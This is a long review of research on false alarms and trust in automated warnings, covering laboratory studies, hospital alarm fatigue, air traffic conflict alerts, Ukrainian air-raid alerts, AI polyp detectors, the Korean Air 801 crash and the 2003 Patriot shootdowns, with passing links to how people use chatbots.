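The quality of the alerts may explain why the two studies differ. About 70% of the alerts were true in Wickens and Colcombe's second experiment, compared with 56% in Dixon and colleagues' false-alarm-prone system. Wickens and Colcombe warned against extending their result to systems in which well under half of the alerts are true, where the small cry-wolf effects they saw might grow.

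### The 70% estimate

The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment did worse on average with the imperfect alerts than with none. This fits a widely cited estimate from Wickens and Dixon's 2007 meta-analysis of 22 studies, which found that people were likely to do worse with an aid than without it when the aid was less than about 70% reliable. The joint performance of person and machine rose steadily with the machine's reliability.

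Reliability here means the share of all the machine's judgements that are correct, including its silences, which is very different from the share of its alarms that are true. The radar sensor in the earlier example is 95% reliable, well above the 70% threshold, but only 16% of its alarms are true when 1% of occasions are attacks. At the same rate of attacks, a broken alarm that never sounds would be 99% reliable. The 70% threshold therefore makes more sense in laboratories, where dangers are common, than in places where they are rare.

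In *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, Monfort (2017) examined whether the threshold held for soldiers looking for vehicles on a battlefield. The threshold depended on the type of error, the distance of the target, and whether the task was finding or identifying a vehicle. There was also little consistency between thresholds based on different measures of performance. Ratings of trust and workload changed less than performance did, so people may not notice when an aid starts to make them perform worse.

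Aviation authorities did not treat the 70% figure as settled either. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) ran a new meta-analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration to find out whether there was a valid accuracy standard for the software that predicts conflicts for air traffic controllers. There is as much reason to be wary of inferring from the figure that a 30% hallucination rate is tolerable. The estimate comes from machines that detect a condition, and an invented paragraph can do more or less damage than a false alarm, depending on what someone does with it.

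### Results that do not fit

In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), Song and Wolfe showed 48 licensed drivers short dashcam clips and asked them to press a key when they saw a hazard that called for an immediate response. Half the clips contained one. Three quick beeps sometimes sounded as the hazard began. The beeps were right 80% of the time for one group and 50% for the other. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately with the beeps than without them, although people who simply followed the predictive value should have used an alarm that was right 80% of the time. In a Bayesian analysis, the speed data were about 12 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one, and the accuracy data about 19 times more likely.

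Beeps had helped in an earlier experiment with 46 other drivers, where every clip contained a hazard and the beeps were sometimes missing but never false. The earliest beeps, which came half a second before the hazard, sped up responses by about 0.4 seconds. Song and Wolfe suspect that false alarms explain the difference between the two experiments. They suggest that people may tolerate a certain number of false alarms in a session, regardless of what share of the warnings are false. Even the group with the better beeps heard 20 false alarms, whereas several simulator studies in which warnings remained useful had eight or fewer. If the number matters more than the share, a heavy user of a good system might give up on it sooner than an occasional user of a poor one. Nobody has shown this, but it would be a problem for armies that want staff to use language models all day.

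False alarms may not fully explain the result, because the second experiment also halved the share of clips with a hazard and asked drivers to detect hazards before locating them. The drivers could also see the road for themselves and were right more than 90% of the time, so the beeps could help them only a little. They did not ignore the beeps completely, since a false beep made them quicker to report that a clip was safe. Someone who is already good at a task may have little use for a warning, and in that case ignoring it would not be disuse.

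An older experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001), found the opposite problem. Participants adjusted only partly to the quality of the warnings and kept responding to worthless ones until the end. The worthless warnings were particularly hard to ignore when the display combined them with the information participants were judging. Together with the excess checking in the chemical plant, this is evidence that people can keep attending to a bad alarm for longer than it deserves.

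A single false alarm can strongly affect how people respond to the next alarm, but the effect can fade quickly. Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, put 80 drivers in a motorway simulator and gave each three warnings that an emergency vehicle was coming up behind. One of the three was false. Drivers whose first warning was false held up the next emergency vehicle by 8.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.6 seconds for drivers whose first warning was true. By the third warning, which was true for everyone, both groups had received one true and one false warning, and they caused similar delays of about four seconds. This suggests that drivers were updating a rough estimate of the system's reliability, and that one true warning could undo much of the effect of a false one. The experiment gave only three warnings in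 under half an hour, so it can't show whether trust would recover as easily after months of errors.

### Students, short sessions and frequent emergencies

Weibull and colleagues recruited drivers with a mean age of 53, only ten of whom came from a campus. Most participants in the other experiments were students or drivers of student age. They had no career or professional duty at stake and no commander to answer to. In the chemical plant experiment, participants lost two points for missing a fault, and the largest bonus in the second experiment was €15.

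Low stakes could bias the results in either direction. Manzey and colleagues think that equal penalties for misses and false alarms may have led their students to ignore more alarms than operators would. They also note that responding took a couple of clicks, while a real response often takes a lot of work, so they may have overestimated how readily people act on good alarms. Their students also knew the exact quality of the alarm, which operators usually have to work out from experience.

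The dangers in these experiments were also far too common to be realistic. Researchers need enough true alarms to measure a response, so even the rarest faults in the chemical plant affected one container in 20. Song and Wolfe's drivers faced about 100 hazards in a block of 200 clips, and Wickens and Colcombe acknowledged that real airspace has fewer conflicts than their display. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how people respond after weeks without seeing a true alarm.

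Participants could also ignore the alarm, but they couldn't switch it off for good or choose a different tool. Song and Wolfe point out that drivers who choose to use a warning system probably trust it more than volunteers who encounter one in a laboratory, while annoyed drivers may disable theirs. The experiments measured how people respond to individual alarms, so they are weak evidence on whether an officer would stop using a chatbot altogether.

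## Field records from hospitals, air traffic control and air-raid warning

Nurses, doctors and air traffic controllers work with the same alarms for years, so records of their behaviour cover a much longer exposure to false alarms than any laboratory session. But the alarms were not randomly assigned, so a nurse whose patient's monitor keeps going off may also have a sicker patient and less time. The findings also conflict. Nurses respond more slowly after a run of needless alarms, while controllers at centres with many false alerts seem to do as well as controllers elsewhere.

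### Alarms at the bedside

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every alarm from the patient monitors in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during the 31 days of March 2013. Most of the 2,558,760 alarms were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythm disturbances against the full heart tracings and other signals, and judged 88.8% false. That is a predictive value of about 11%, close to that of the worst alarm in Manzey and colleagues' chemical plant. Students mostly ignored that alarm when they had no way to check it.

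Even correct alarms often required no action, and these are called nuisance alarms. Of 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially lethal heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat. Hospital researchers usually count false and nuisance alarms together as "non-actionable". *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a 2026 review, reports that roughly 72% to 99% of intensive care alarms were non-actionable in older studies and up to 94% in recent reviews, so there is little sign that newer monitors have solved the problem.

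Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how staff responded. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) measured this in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*. They filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours at a children's hospital, using up to six small cameras in patients' rooms. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, only 13% in intensive care and 1% on an ordinary ward called for action. Whenever a potentially critical alarm went off with no clinician in the room, the researchers timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a door or window. They compared that time with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. The table shows how many minutes passed before nurses had answered half, and then nine-tenths, of the alarms.

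| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered | Intensive care: nine-tenths answered | Ward: half answered | Ward: nine-tenths answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 18.6 | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 22.5 | 11.6 | 44.6 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 32.0 | 8.3 | 63.8 |

In intensive care, the typical response time rose from under two minutes to 16 minutes, though the 16-minute figure comes from only 27 alarms. On the ward, the typical response time hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower.

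Bonafide and colleagues say only that this is consistent with alarm fatigue, because they had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or severity of illness. It could also reflect reasonable judgment, since a nurse who has visited a room five times in two hours and found nothing wrong has good reason to expect the sixth alarm to be false too.

If the alarms did cause the delay, their number probably mattered more than any loss of belief in them, which fits alarm fatigue better than the cry-wolf effect. About 99% of the ward's alarms required no action, so a nurse who had heard 80 had hardly more reason to doubt the next one than a nurse who had heard 20.

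*Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017), a later study, found that the average response time was more than ten minutes and fewer than 1% of alarms were actionable. It's hard to say whether such slowness is disuse. If each visit to the room took three minutes and 1% of alarms were actionable, nurses would spend five hours on visits for every one that was needed. Five hours is little time to spend if the child has stopped breathing, but a lot if the child needs a slight change in oxygen.

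Staff in Swedish emergency departments slowed much less under frequent alarms. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms at three hospitals. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones after 132. The rural hospital averaged about 30 alarms an hour and the two busier ones about 120. The researchers estimated that a difference of that size would delay confirmation by about 19 seconds for a low-severity alarm and by less than one second for a high-severity one. These times measure when staff confirmed an alarm, whereas the cameras recorded staff going to see the patient.

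### What nurses report

Nurses describe a worse problem than the timings show. Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, reviewed 13 studies, many of which relied on nurses' self-reports. In one, 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to alarms being silenced or ignored, and in another, 81% said alarms added to their workload.

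These answers show that the problem is widely felt, but they don't measure how many alarms a nurse ignored or whether any of those alarms mattered. The review accepted studies regardless of their quality. Nurses with more compassion fatigue, a kind of emotional exhaustion from caring for others, also report more alarm fatigue, and either could worsen the other.

A survey about fatigue can miss disuse and record it as a good result. One clinician in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, described feeling no fatigue from the hospital's software alerts because staff didn't rely on them.

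*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, another 2026 review, found mainly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies. In a few cases, staff deliberately disabled or avoided alarms because nurses had been unable to keep up with them in the past. An officer who gives up on a chatbot is doing something closer to switching an alarm off than to answering it late.

### Reminders that give advice

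Some alerts in medical software are more like advice than a bedside alarm is, because they recommend an action in words and the clinician accepts or overrides it. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The software had given them about 1.27 million care reminders, such as a prompt to offer a flu vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

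The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. A clinician's acceptance rate for reminders was about 30% lower with each additional reminder per visit, and about 10% lower with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits a clinician had made no difference. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings overall, which left almost no room for fatigue to lower the figure further.

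These are comparisons between clinicians, not an experiment. Those who receive more reminders per visit tend to have sicker patients, although the result held after adjustment for the number of illnesses. Simple overload doesn't explain why clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more of their care reminders. The reason may be some difference in their patients that the records didn't capture.

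Ancker and colleagues also tested whether clinicians get used to a reminder. If they do, acceptance should be high when the reminder is new and then fall. Of the six new reminders they followed, only one showed this pattern. It was for flu vaccination in older patients, and acceptance probably fell because patients who came late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. In another study they cite, however, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

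Much of the overriding may have been sensible, because advice that doesn't suit a patient usually still won't suit them a few months later. Clinicians overrode 88% of a reminder's repeats for the same patient when they had overridden it the first time, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. But nobody reviewed the overrides to see which were correct.

Nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept drug warnings, even after adjustment for differences between their patients. Ancker and colleagues suggest that one reason may be nurse practitioners' shorter training in pharmacology. If so, people override advice more often when they know more about the subject themselves.

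### An AI detector with fewer false alarms

The closest field comparison of an AI system that gives many false alarms with one that gives fewer comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studied two detectors that draw a green box on the screen around a suspected polyp. Both found all 80 polyps in the test videos. On videos without polyps, one gave 3.3 false alarms a minute and the other 1.2. Eight doctors in Seoul then examined 3,047 patients using one detector, the other, or neither.

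Without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 44.3% of patients. The rate was 43.4% with the noisier detector and 50.4% with the quieter one.

Chung and colleagues suspect a cry-wolf effect, but distraction is at least as good an explanation. The false boxes may have drawn doctors' attention to harmless spots and away from real growths. Among patients who had growths removed, the share with nothing clinically significant in the tissue was 24% without AI, 29% with the noisier detector and 21% with the quieter one. If doctors had stopped believing the noisier detector's green boxes, they should have removed harmless tissue less often.

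The false alarms may not account for the whole difference either. The researchers did not assign patients at random, and the noisier detector was a prototype with different training data. It also reacted to polyps about half a second sooner, and its false boxes more often stayed on the screen long enough for a doctor to notice.

### Controllers who act before the alert

En route air traffic controllers, who handle aircraft between airports, watch them on radar. A computer projects the aircraft's paths and gives a conflict alert when two are about to come closer than the rules allow. Some accounts of mid-air collisions had partly blamed a cry-wolf effect from these alerts. Christopher Wickens, the psychologist who had run the cockpit alert experiments with Colcombe, looked for the effect in radar records.

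*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed the flight paths around 495 conflict alerts to determine whether each alert was true and whether and when the controller had changed an aircraft's path. It found that 45% of the alerts were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58% between centres.

There was no evidence that controllers at centres with more false alerts missed more true alerts or answered them later, as the cry-wolf effect would predict. Those centres had more alerts without a response, but nothing indicated that the additional ones were true. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), the conference version of the work, covered 497 alerts at five facilities and also found that centres with more false alerts did not have more actual losses of separation.

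The likely reason is that the controllers had independent information. They could see the aircraft on their screens, and they often changed a flight path before the alert went off. A controller who is already watching two aircraft converge will separate them whether or not they trust the alert, and can dismiss an alert when two aircraft are clearly going to miss each other.

Another result supports this explanation. When a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the system's silence and complied less with its alerts. With a poorer picture of the conflict, they seem to have waited for an alert and then hesitated when it came. Wickens and colleagues recommended improving the system for such conflicts but otherwise saw no need for major changes to how it calculates alerts.

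The alerts may also have been too accurate to cause much of a cry-wolf effect. Even at the worst centre, about 42% were true, and in Getty and colleagues' experiment most responses were still quick when only 39% of alerts were true. A comparison of a handful of centres could also easily miss a modest effect.

Two years earlier, researchers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had reached a more worrying conclusion, after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) matched 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings with recordings of what controllers said. En route controllers gave no response to 62% of the conflict alerts and 91% of the low-altitude warnings. For controllers handling traffic near airports, the figures were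 44% and 61%.

In 67% of the conflicts that controllers responded to, they responded before the alert. When they first responded after the alert, they typically took more than a minute, which suggests that many let the situation develop before deciding what to do. Some alerts needed no response. About half of the aircraft in en route conflict alerts were on special flights, such as military aircraft in reserved airspace, and controllers had often agreed their movements in advance.

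Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were nuisance alerts or unnecessary, figures equal to the share that got no response plus the share that controllers had already dealt with. A year later, *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2008) called 62% of en route conflict alerts and 44% of those near airports unnecessary, which are the shares that got no response. The researchers classed alerts as unnecessary partly because controllers had ignored them, so neither estimate can show that controllers were right to do so.

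The outcomes are better evidence. In a larger FAA sample, none of the 1,573 conflict alerts and 480 low-altitude warnings ended in a recorded operational error. But serious failures are rare, and with a sample of that size, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 700.

Allendoerfer and colleagues wanted the FAA to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority because the alerts might desensitise controllers, but did not measure whether this had happened. Wickens and colleagues came closer to measuring it and found no sign of desensitisation. The two projects may have used some of the same data, though, since both covered five en route centres and Wickens commented on the FAA analysis.

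An alert system in West Africa performed much worse. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) reports that three experienced controllers reviewed all 315 short-term conflict alerts from one stretch of upper airspace between January and November 2023. They judged 313 of them false, a predictive value of 0.6%. In 229 cases, the system had failed to merge two position signals from one aircraft and warned of a conflict between them.

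No incidents followed. The controllers also had other, accurate alerts that warned them of conflicts earlier. However, two true alerts are far too few to show whether controllers had become slower to answer them.

In a survey of 26 controllers, 19 (73%) said they analysed a false alert before acknowledging it, and the other seven said they simply inhibited it. If the 19 described their behaviour accurately, most controllers still check an alarm that is wrong more than 99% of the time. The seven blamed the high frequency of the alerts, but the whole airspace averaged less than one a day, so their behaviour looks more like a cry-wolf effect than fatigue from the number of alerts.

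### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

People under air attack have less information than a controller with a radar display. Someone who hears a siren usually can't see the missile or drone, and the alert covers a much larger area than any one strike will hit. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) used mobile phone location data to measure how people moved after air-raid alerts. The researchers concluded that the response had saved lives but had weakened as the war went on.

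Phone data record what people did, which makes them better evidence than a survey, but they don't show why. Residents may have come to doubt the alerts, or they may have believed them and become used to the danger. The data also don't show whether someone whose phone stayed in a flat moved to a corridor away from the windows.

A siren can correctly warn of an attack on a region even if nearly every street in it is spared. Residents who judge the siren by what happens nearby will experience mostly false alarms, each of which may have cut short a night's sleep. If they then go to the shelter less often, the reason could be a considered decision, a mistaken one, or exhaustion, and movement data alone can't distinguish between these.

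### Why the records disagree

Access to independent information probably explains much of the difference between nurses and controllers. At the children's hospital, most alarms also sent a text message to the nurse's phone, but it contained only the room number and the word "monitor". A nurse elsewhere on the ward had to walk to the room to learn more. A controller can judge most alerts by glancing at the screen. This agrees with the laboratory finding that people rarely ignore alarms they can check quickly.

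However, people with independent information can perform the task well even if they stop using the alarm. A controller who had stopped paying attention to conflict alerts would still have separated the aircraft, and the radar record would look much the same. The missing cry-wolf effect is therefore good evidence that bad alerts need not harm the performance of skilled people who can see the situation for themselves, but weaker evidence that those people went on using the alerts.

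Responses also differ greatly in the time and effort they take. A traffic advisory, in which a controller tells a pilot where another aircraft is, takes about 11 seconds of conversation. Among aircraft that received any response to a conflict, 91% got an advisory or alert, and only about a third got an instruction such as a turn or a change of altitude, which makes more work for everyone. A nurse who responds to an alarm has to interrupt other work, and a family in Ukraine that responds to an air-raid warning may have to spend hours in a shelter.

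The effect of workload is harder to assess. The number of visits didn't affect how the New York clinicians responded to reminders, but the number of reminders within a visit did, so having several things compete for attention at once may matter more than having a long day. The Philadelphia recordings can't show whether this is also true of nurses, because a very sick child can cause both more alarms and more work.

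The alarms also differed in quality. More than half of the American conflict alerts were true, while 1% of the ward alarms called for action. That gap alone could explain much of the disagreement. None of these studies varied information, workload, consequences and alarm quality separately, so they don't show how much each contributes.

### Adjusting the alarms

Hospitals can reduce needless alarms by fitting the settings to the patient. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of this in a simulated ward, where 30 nurses and nursing assistants looked after three mannequins alongside other tasks. Half of them received 18 alarms under the default settings. The other half received 11, because the researchers had removed seven that called for no action. Participants addressed 69% of alarms under the default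 settings and 87% under the adjusted ones. The group with the adjusted settings also made fewer errors and perceived a lower workload.

The rise from 69% to 87% is less impressive than it looks. That is about 12 of 18 alarms addressed with the default settings, and between nine and ten of 11 with the adjusted settings. Both sets contained the same eight alarms that needed action, so participants with the default settings could have answered all eight, skipped only some of the unimportant ones, and still had a lower percentage. The lower error rate and workload are therefore better arguments for adjusting the settings.

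Training and written guidance may help too. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive care nurses responded effectively to 39% of alarms before a manual was introduced and to 47% afterwards. An effective response meant checking the alarm, interpreting the patient's signs and then dealing with the cause or telling a doctor.

The best way to cut useless alarms depends on where they come from. Ancker and colleagues would start by cutting reminders that repeat earlier ones for the same patient. Diack and colleagues recommend merging the two position signals properly, which would remove most of the false alerts in their record without making the system less sensitive to real conflicts. Allendoerfer and colleagues proposed a snooze function that would bring back a suppressed alert if the situation got worse, and displays that become more obvious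 as the danger grows.

The person who hears the alarm isn't always allowed to make such changes. At the children's hospital where Bonafide and colleagues filmed, nurses needed a physician's order to change a patient's alarm limits.

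## Accident and inquiry reports from aviation and air defence

An organisation that can adjust an alarm can also switch it off for everyone. On Guam, the FAA shut down almost all of a low-altitude warning system because it gave too many nuisance alerts. In August 1997 an airliner flew into a hill that the system had once covered. Inquiries into such accidents reconstruct a few minutes of behaviour in much more detail than hospital or radar records can. They also cover a military case that is hard to reconcile with the cry-wolf argument. Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, after weeks in which their radars had been showing missiles that did not exist.

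### A warning switched off on Guam

Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747 from Seoul, hit Nimitz Hill at 1:42 a.m. on 6 August 1997 while approaching Guam's airport through rain, about three miles short of the runway. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps and level off at set heights. The captain, who was tired and had probably expected to see the runway, went below each step too early.

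The radar on Guam had a minimum safe altitude warning, software that alerts a controller when an aircraft is too low. According to *Boeing 747-300*, the FAA's account of the accident, the warning originally covered everything within 54 nautical miles of the radar. The agency restricted it because of nuisance alerts, leaving only a ring one mile wide, between 54 and 55 miles out. That ring is less than 4% of the area within 55 miles, and none of it is near the airport. Investigators concluded that the original settings would have given the controller 64 seconds' warning.

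The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) gave the probable cause as the captain's poor briefing and execution of the approach and the other two crew members' failure to check it. It listed the FAA's "intentional inhibition" of the warning system and the agency's failure to manage the system adequately as contributing factors.

Nuisance alarms therefore did lead to the loss of a badly needed warning, but through an FAA decision that applied to every controller on the island rather than through the cry-wolf effect. Controllers received no alert for flight 801, so even a controller who always responded to alerts could not have responded to one.

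It is less clear that the old settings would have saved the aircraft. The controller had stopped monitoring the flight after handing it over to the tower. An alert would have left 64 seconds for the controller to notice it and warn the pilots, and for the pilots to climb. Controllers used to constant nuisance alerts might have been slow to react, and in the FAA's later recordings most low-altitude warnings got no response. It would have been better to find out where the nuisance alerts came from and change the settings there than to keep the alarm as it was or silence it almost everywhere.

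### Warnings in the cockpit

The pilots of flight 801 had their own warning system, which measured their height above the ground directly below. About 27 seconds before the crash it called out "500 feet", and the first officer sounded astonished. It then announced that the aircraft had reached its minimum height and gave a "sink rate" alert, which means an aircraft is descending too fast. The first officer said the rate, 1,400 feet per minute, was "ok". The first officer proposed abandoning the landing 20 seconds after the 500-foot call, about seven seconds before the aircraft hit the hill.

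Investigators found that the crew was confused by the alerts, preoccupied with whether the guidance beam was working, and unprepared because of the inadequate briefing. Although the case resembles a cry-wolf effect, they did not find that earlier false warnings had made the crew sceptical. US airlines had to install ground-proximity warning systems from the mid-1970s, and the early versions gave many unnecessary warnings, so pilots of that generation had more reason to doubt them. A voice recorder can show that a crew did not act on a warning, but it rarely shows what the crew believed about it.

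Engineers can also automate the response. The US Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, used on F-16 fighters, pulls the aircraft up when it predicts a crash. Its designers prioritised avoiding nuisance activations, so it acts very late, after a pilot aware of the ground would normally have pulled up. This reduces the safety margin, but pilots would have a reason to want the system off if it kept interrupting them when they were flying low on purpose.

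A pilot who pulls up needlessly usually loses a few seconds. In one mode of the Patriot air defence system, the machine acts unless a person stops it, and a false alarm in that mode can kill people.

### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot is a US Army system of radars, computers and launchers that shoots down missiles and aircraft. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator intervenes. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and later led the Army's study of how crews performed in 2003.

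Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to stop the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit. Patriot works in lower and much busier airspace. The Army's original guidance was not to use the automatic mode, but ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for people to control each step of an engagement, so crews switched to it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. In Hawley's account, the Army became complacent about Patriot after that war, which led to unwarranted trust in the automatic mode.

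The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* counts 60 Scud alarms in 1991 that did not correspond to any attack. Misread satellite detections of heat probably caused most of them. The department says many troops and civilians put on protective gear and took shelter, even though it often cancelled the alerts within minutes. It doesn't say how many people stayed where they were, so its account can't rule out a cry-wolf effect. It does suggest that the alarms may have made attacks seem more frequent than they were. If nobody learns that an alarm was false, it can raise people's estimate of the danger instead of lowering their trust in the warning.

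Patriot's first engagement of that war was also a false alarm. Arms Control Wonk's *Missile Defender Day* recounts that a battery fired two missiles at a target that did not exist, in what seemed at the time to be the first wartime interception of a ballistic missile.

### False missile tracks in 2003

Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, reported that in the weeks before the invasion of Iraq, Patriot screens in Kuwait showed friendly aircraft as enemy missiles and, more often, showed missiles where there was nothing. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter, was living with a Patriot battalion at the time. Soldiers were once watching an apparent missile when an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" The soldiers told Riggs's team that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Soldiers tried to work out how to tell false tracks (the computer's records of objects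 the radar appears to be following) from real ones, but Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks for practice.

Riggs put the number of false tracks in the hundreds. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) takes its figure from Riggs, so it is not an independent source. The figure may also include the same false track more than once if it appeared on several batteries' screens.

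There is official evidence that the problem existed, but not of how large it was. An Army information paper, *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), records that Patriot units across the region did not tell each other about the anomalies they had seen. According to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, the Army command in charge of Patriot acknowledged that the radars had regularly malfunctioned until two days before the invasion. Once the war began, signals from the many electronic devices on the battlefield interfered with one another and confused the radars.

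### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry.

The battery's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. It classified objects by how they flew and whether they answered an electronic identification signal. The criteria were very broad because they were based on anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq. A Tornado descending to land fitted them. The aircraft did not answer the encrypted signal, most likely because of a power failure that its cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could not try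 the unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used because it did not have the codes.

The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. It also found that waiting to fire would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

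The crew fired without waiting, and the British board noted that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules. The board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but counted the rules among the causes.

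Official accounts differ on how long the crew had. The British board said about a minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, put it at less than ten seconds. In a minute, the crew might have been able to ask the neighbouring battery what it could see. In ten seconds, it could do little except accept or reject what was on the screen, and better training in spotting false alarms might not have helped much.

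### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired again. According to Hawley (2017), they left batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April the system displayed a false ballistic missile track, later blamed on electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. In Hawley's reconstruction, the interceptor used its own seeker to search for a ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

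Commanders restricted the system's use after a fatal error, but the way they did so contributed to the next one. Because the launchers were on standby, an order that sounded like preparation had the effect of an order to fire.

Central Command gave a different account of the false track. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the command said in its summary that a battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, and that the battalion's control centre then wrongly designated the jet's flight path as a missile track. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, also described the F/A-18 as an aircraft classified as a missile. It said there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of such failures. Riggs reported that none of the battalion's data recorders had been working.

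According to Riggs's unnamed Army sources, the crew had seen many false tracks but believed this one because it did not look like any of the others. Several batteries appeared to be tracking the missile, the display gave a launch point in Iraq, and the predicted point of impact was the battery's own position. If the sources are right, the crew had learned to dismiss one kind of false alarm and then met a more convincing kind. This account needs some caution, because Riggs's report is inconsistent about the Tornado, saying in one place that it appeared on the screen as a ballistic missile and in another that it appeared as a cruise missile.

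The F/A-18's lead aircraft was not shot down, although it appeared as a missile on the screens of another battery, about 100 miles to the south. The sources said that officers there had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, which they had time to do because they were further back.

### Why the false tracks did not lead to disuse

Hawley diagnosed what Parasuraman and Riley call misuse. Crews learned from the Army's culture to trust Patriot "without question", and the Army trained them in drills more than in judgment. The misuse stemmed from much earlier decisions by designers, trainers and commanders. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but crews' training and procedures never included this information.

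Much of the Patriot force may not have known about the false tracks, which would explain some of its trust in the system. According to an internal Army report quoted by Riggs, a battery in Jordan had problems with false tracks before the invasion, but nobody told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. The battery that shot down the Tornado belonged to a different brigade from the one Riggs had watched, and the inquiries do not establish how many false tracks its crew had seen.

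Ignorance of the false tracks can't explain the F/A-18 shootdown, because the battery that fired came from the battalion that had seen them for weeks. That battalion didn't trust the system blindly either. If there were 200 false tracks, and the only real missiles were the nine that Patriot engaged during the war, only about 4% of the tracks were real. Yet Patriot crews shot down only two friendly aircraft, so they, or the people advising them, must have dismissed nearly all of the false tracks. Their mistake with the F/A-18 was to believe one that looked more convincing than the rest. This calculation depends on Riggs's figure, and many of the false tracks appeared before the war, when crews had more time to check.

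Automatic mode also changes what happens when a person does nothing. A nurse who has stopped believing an alarm can ignore it, and it has no further effect. The operator of a Patriot in automatic mode has to step in to prevent a launch, so inattention, hesitation or mild distrust has the same result as trust. The shootdowns are therefore weak evidence about what the operators believed.

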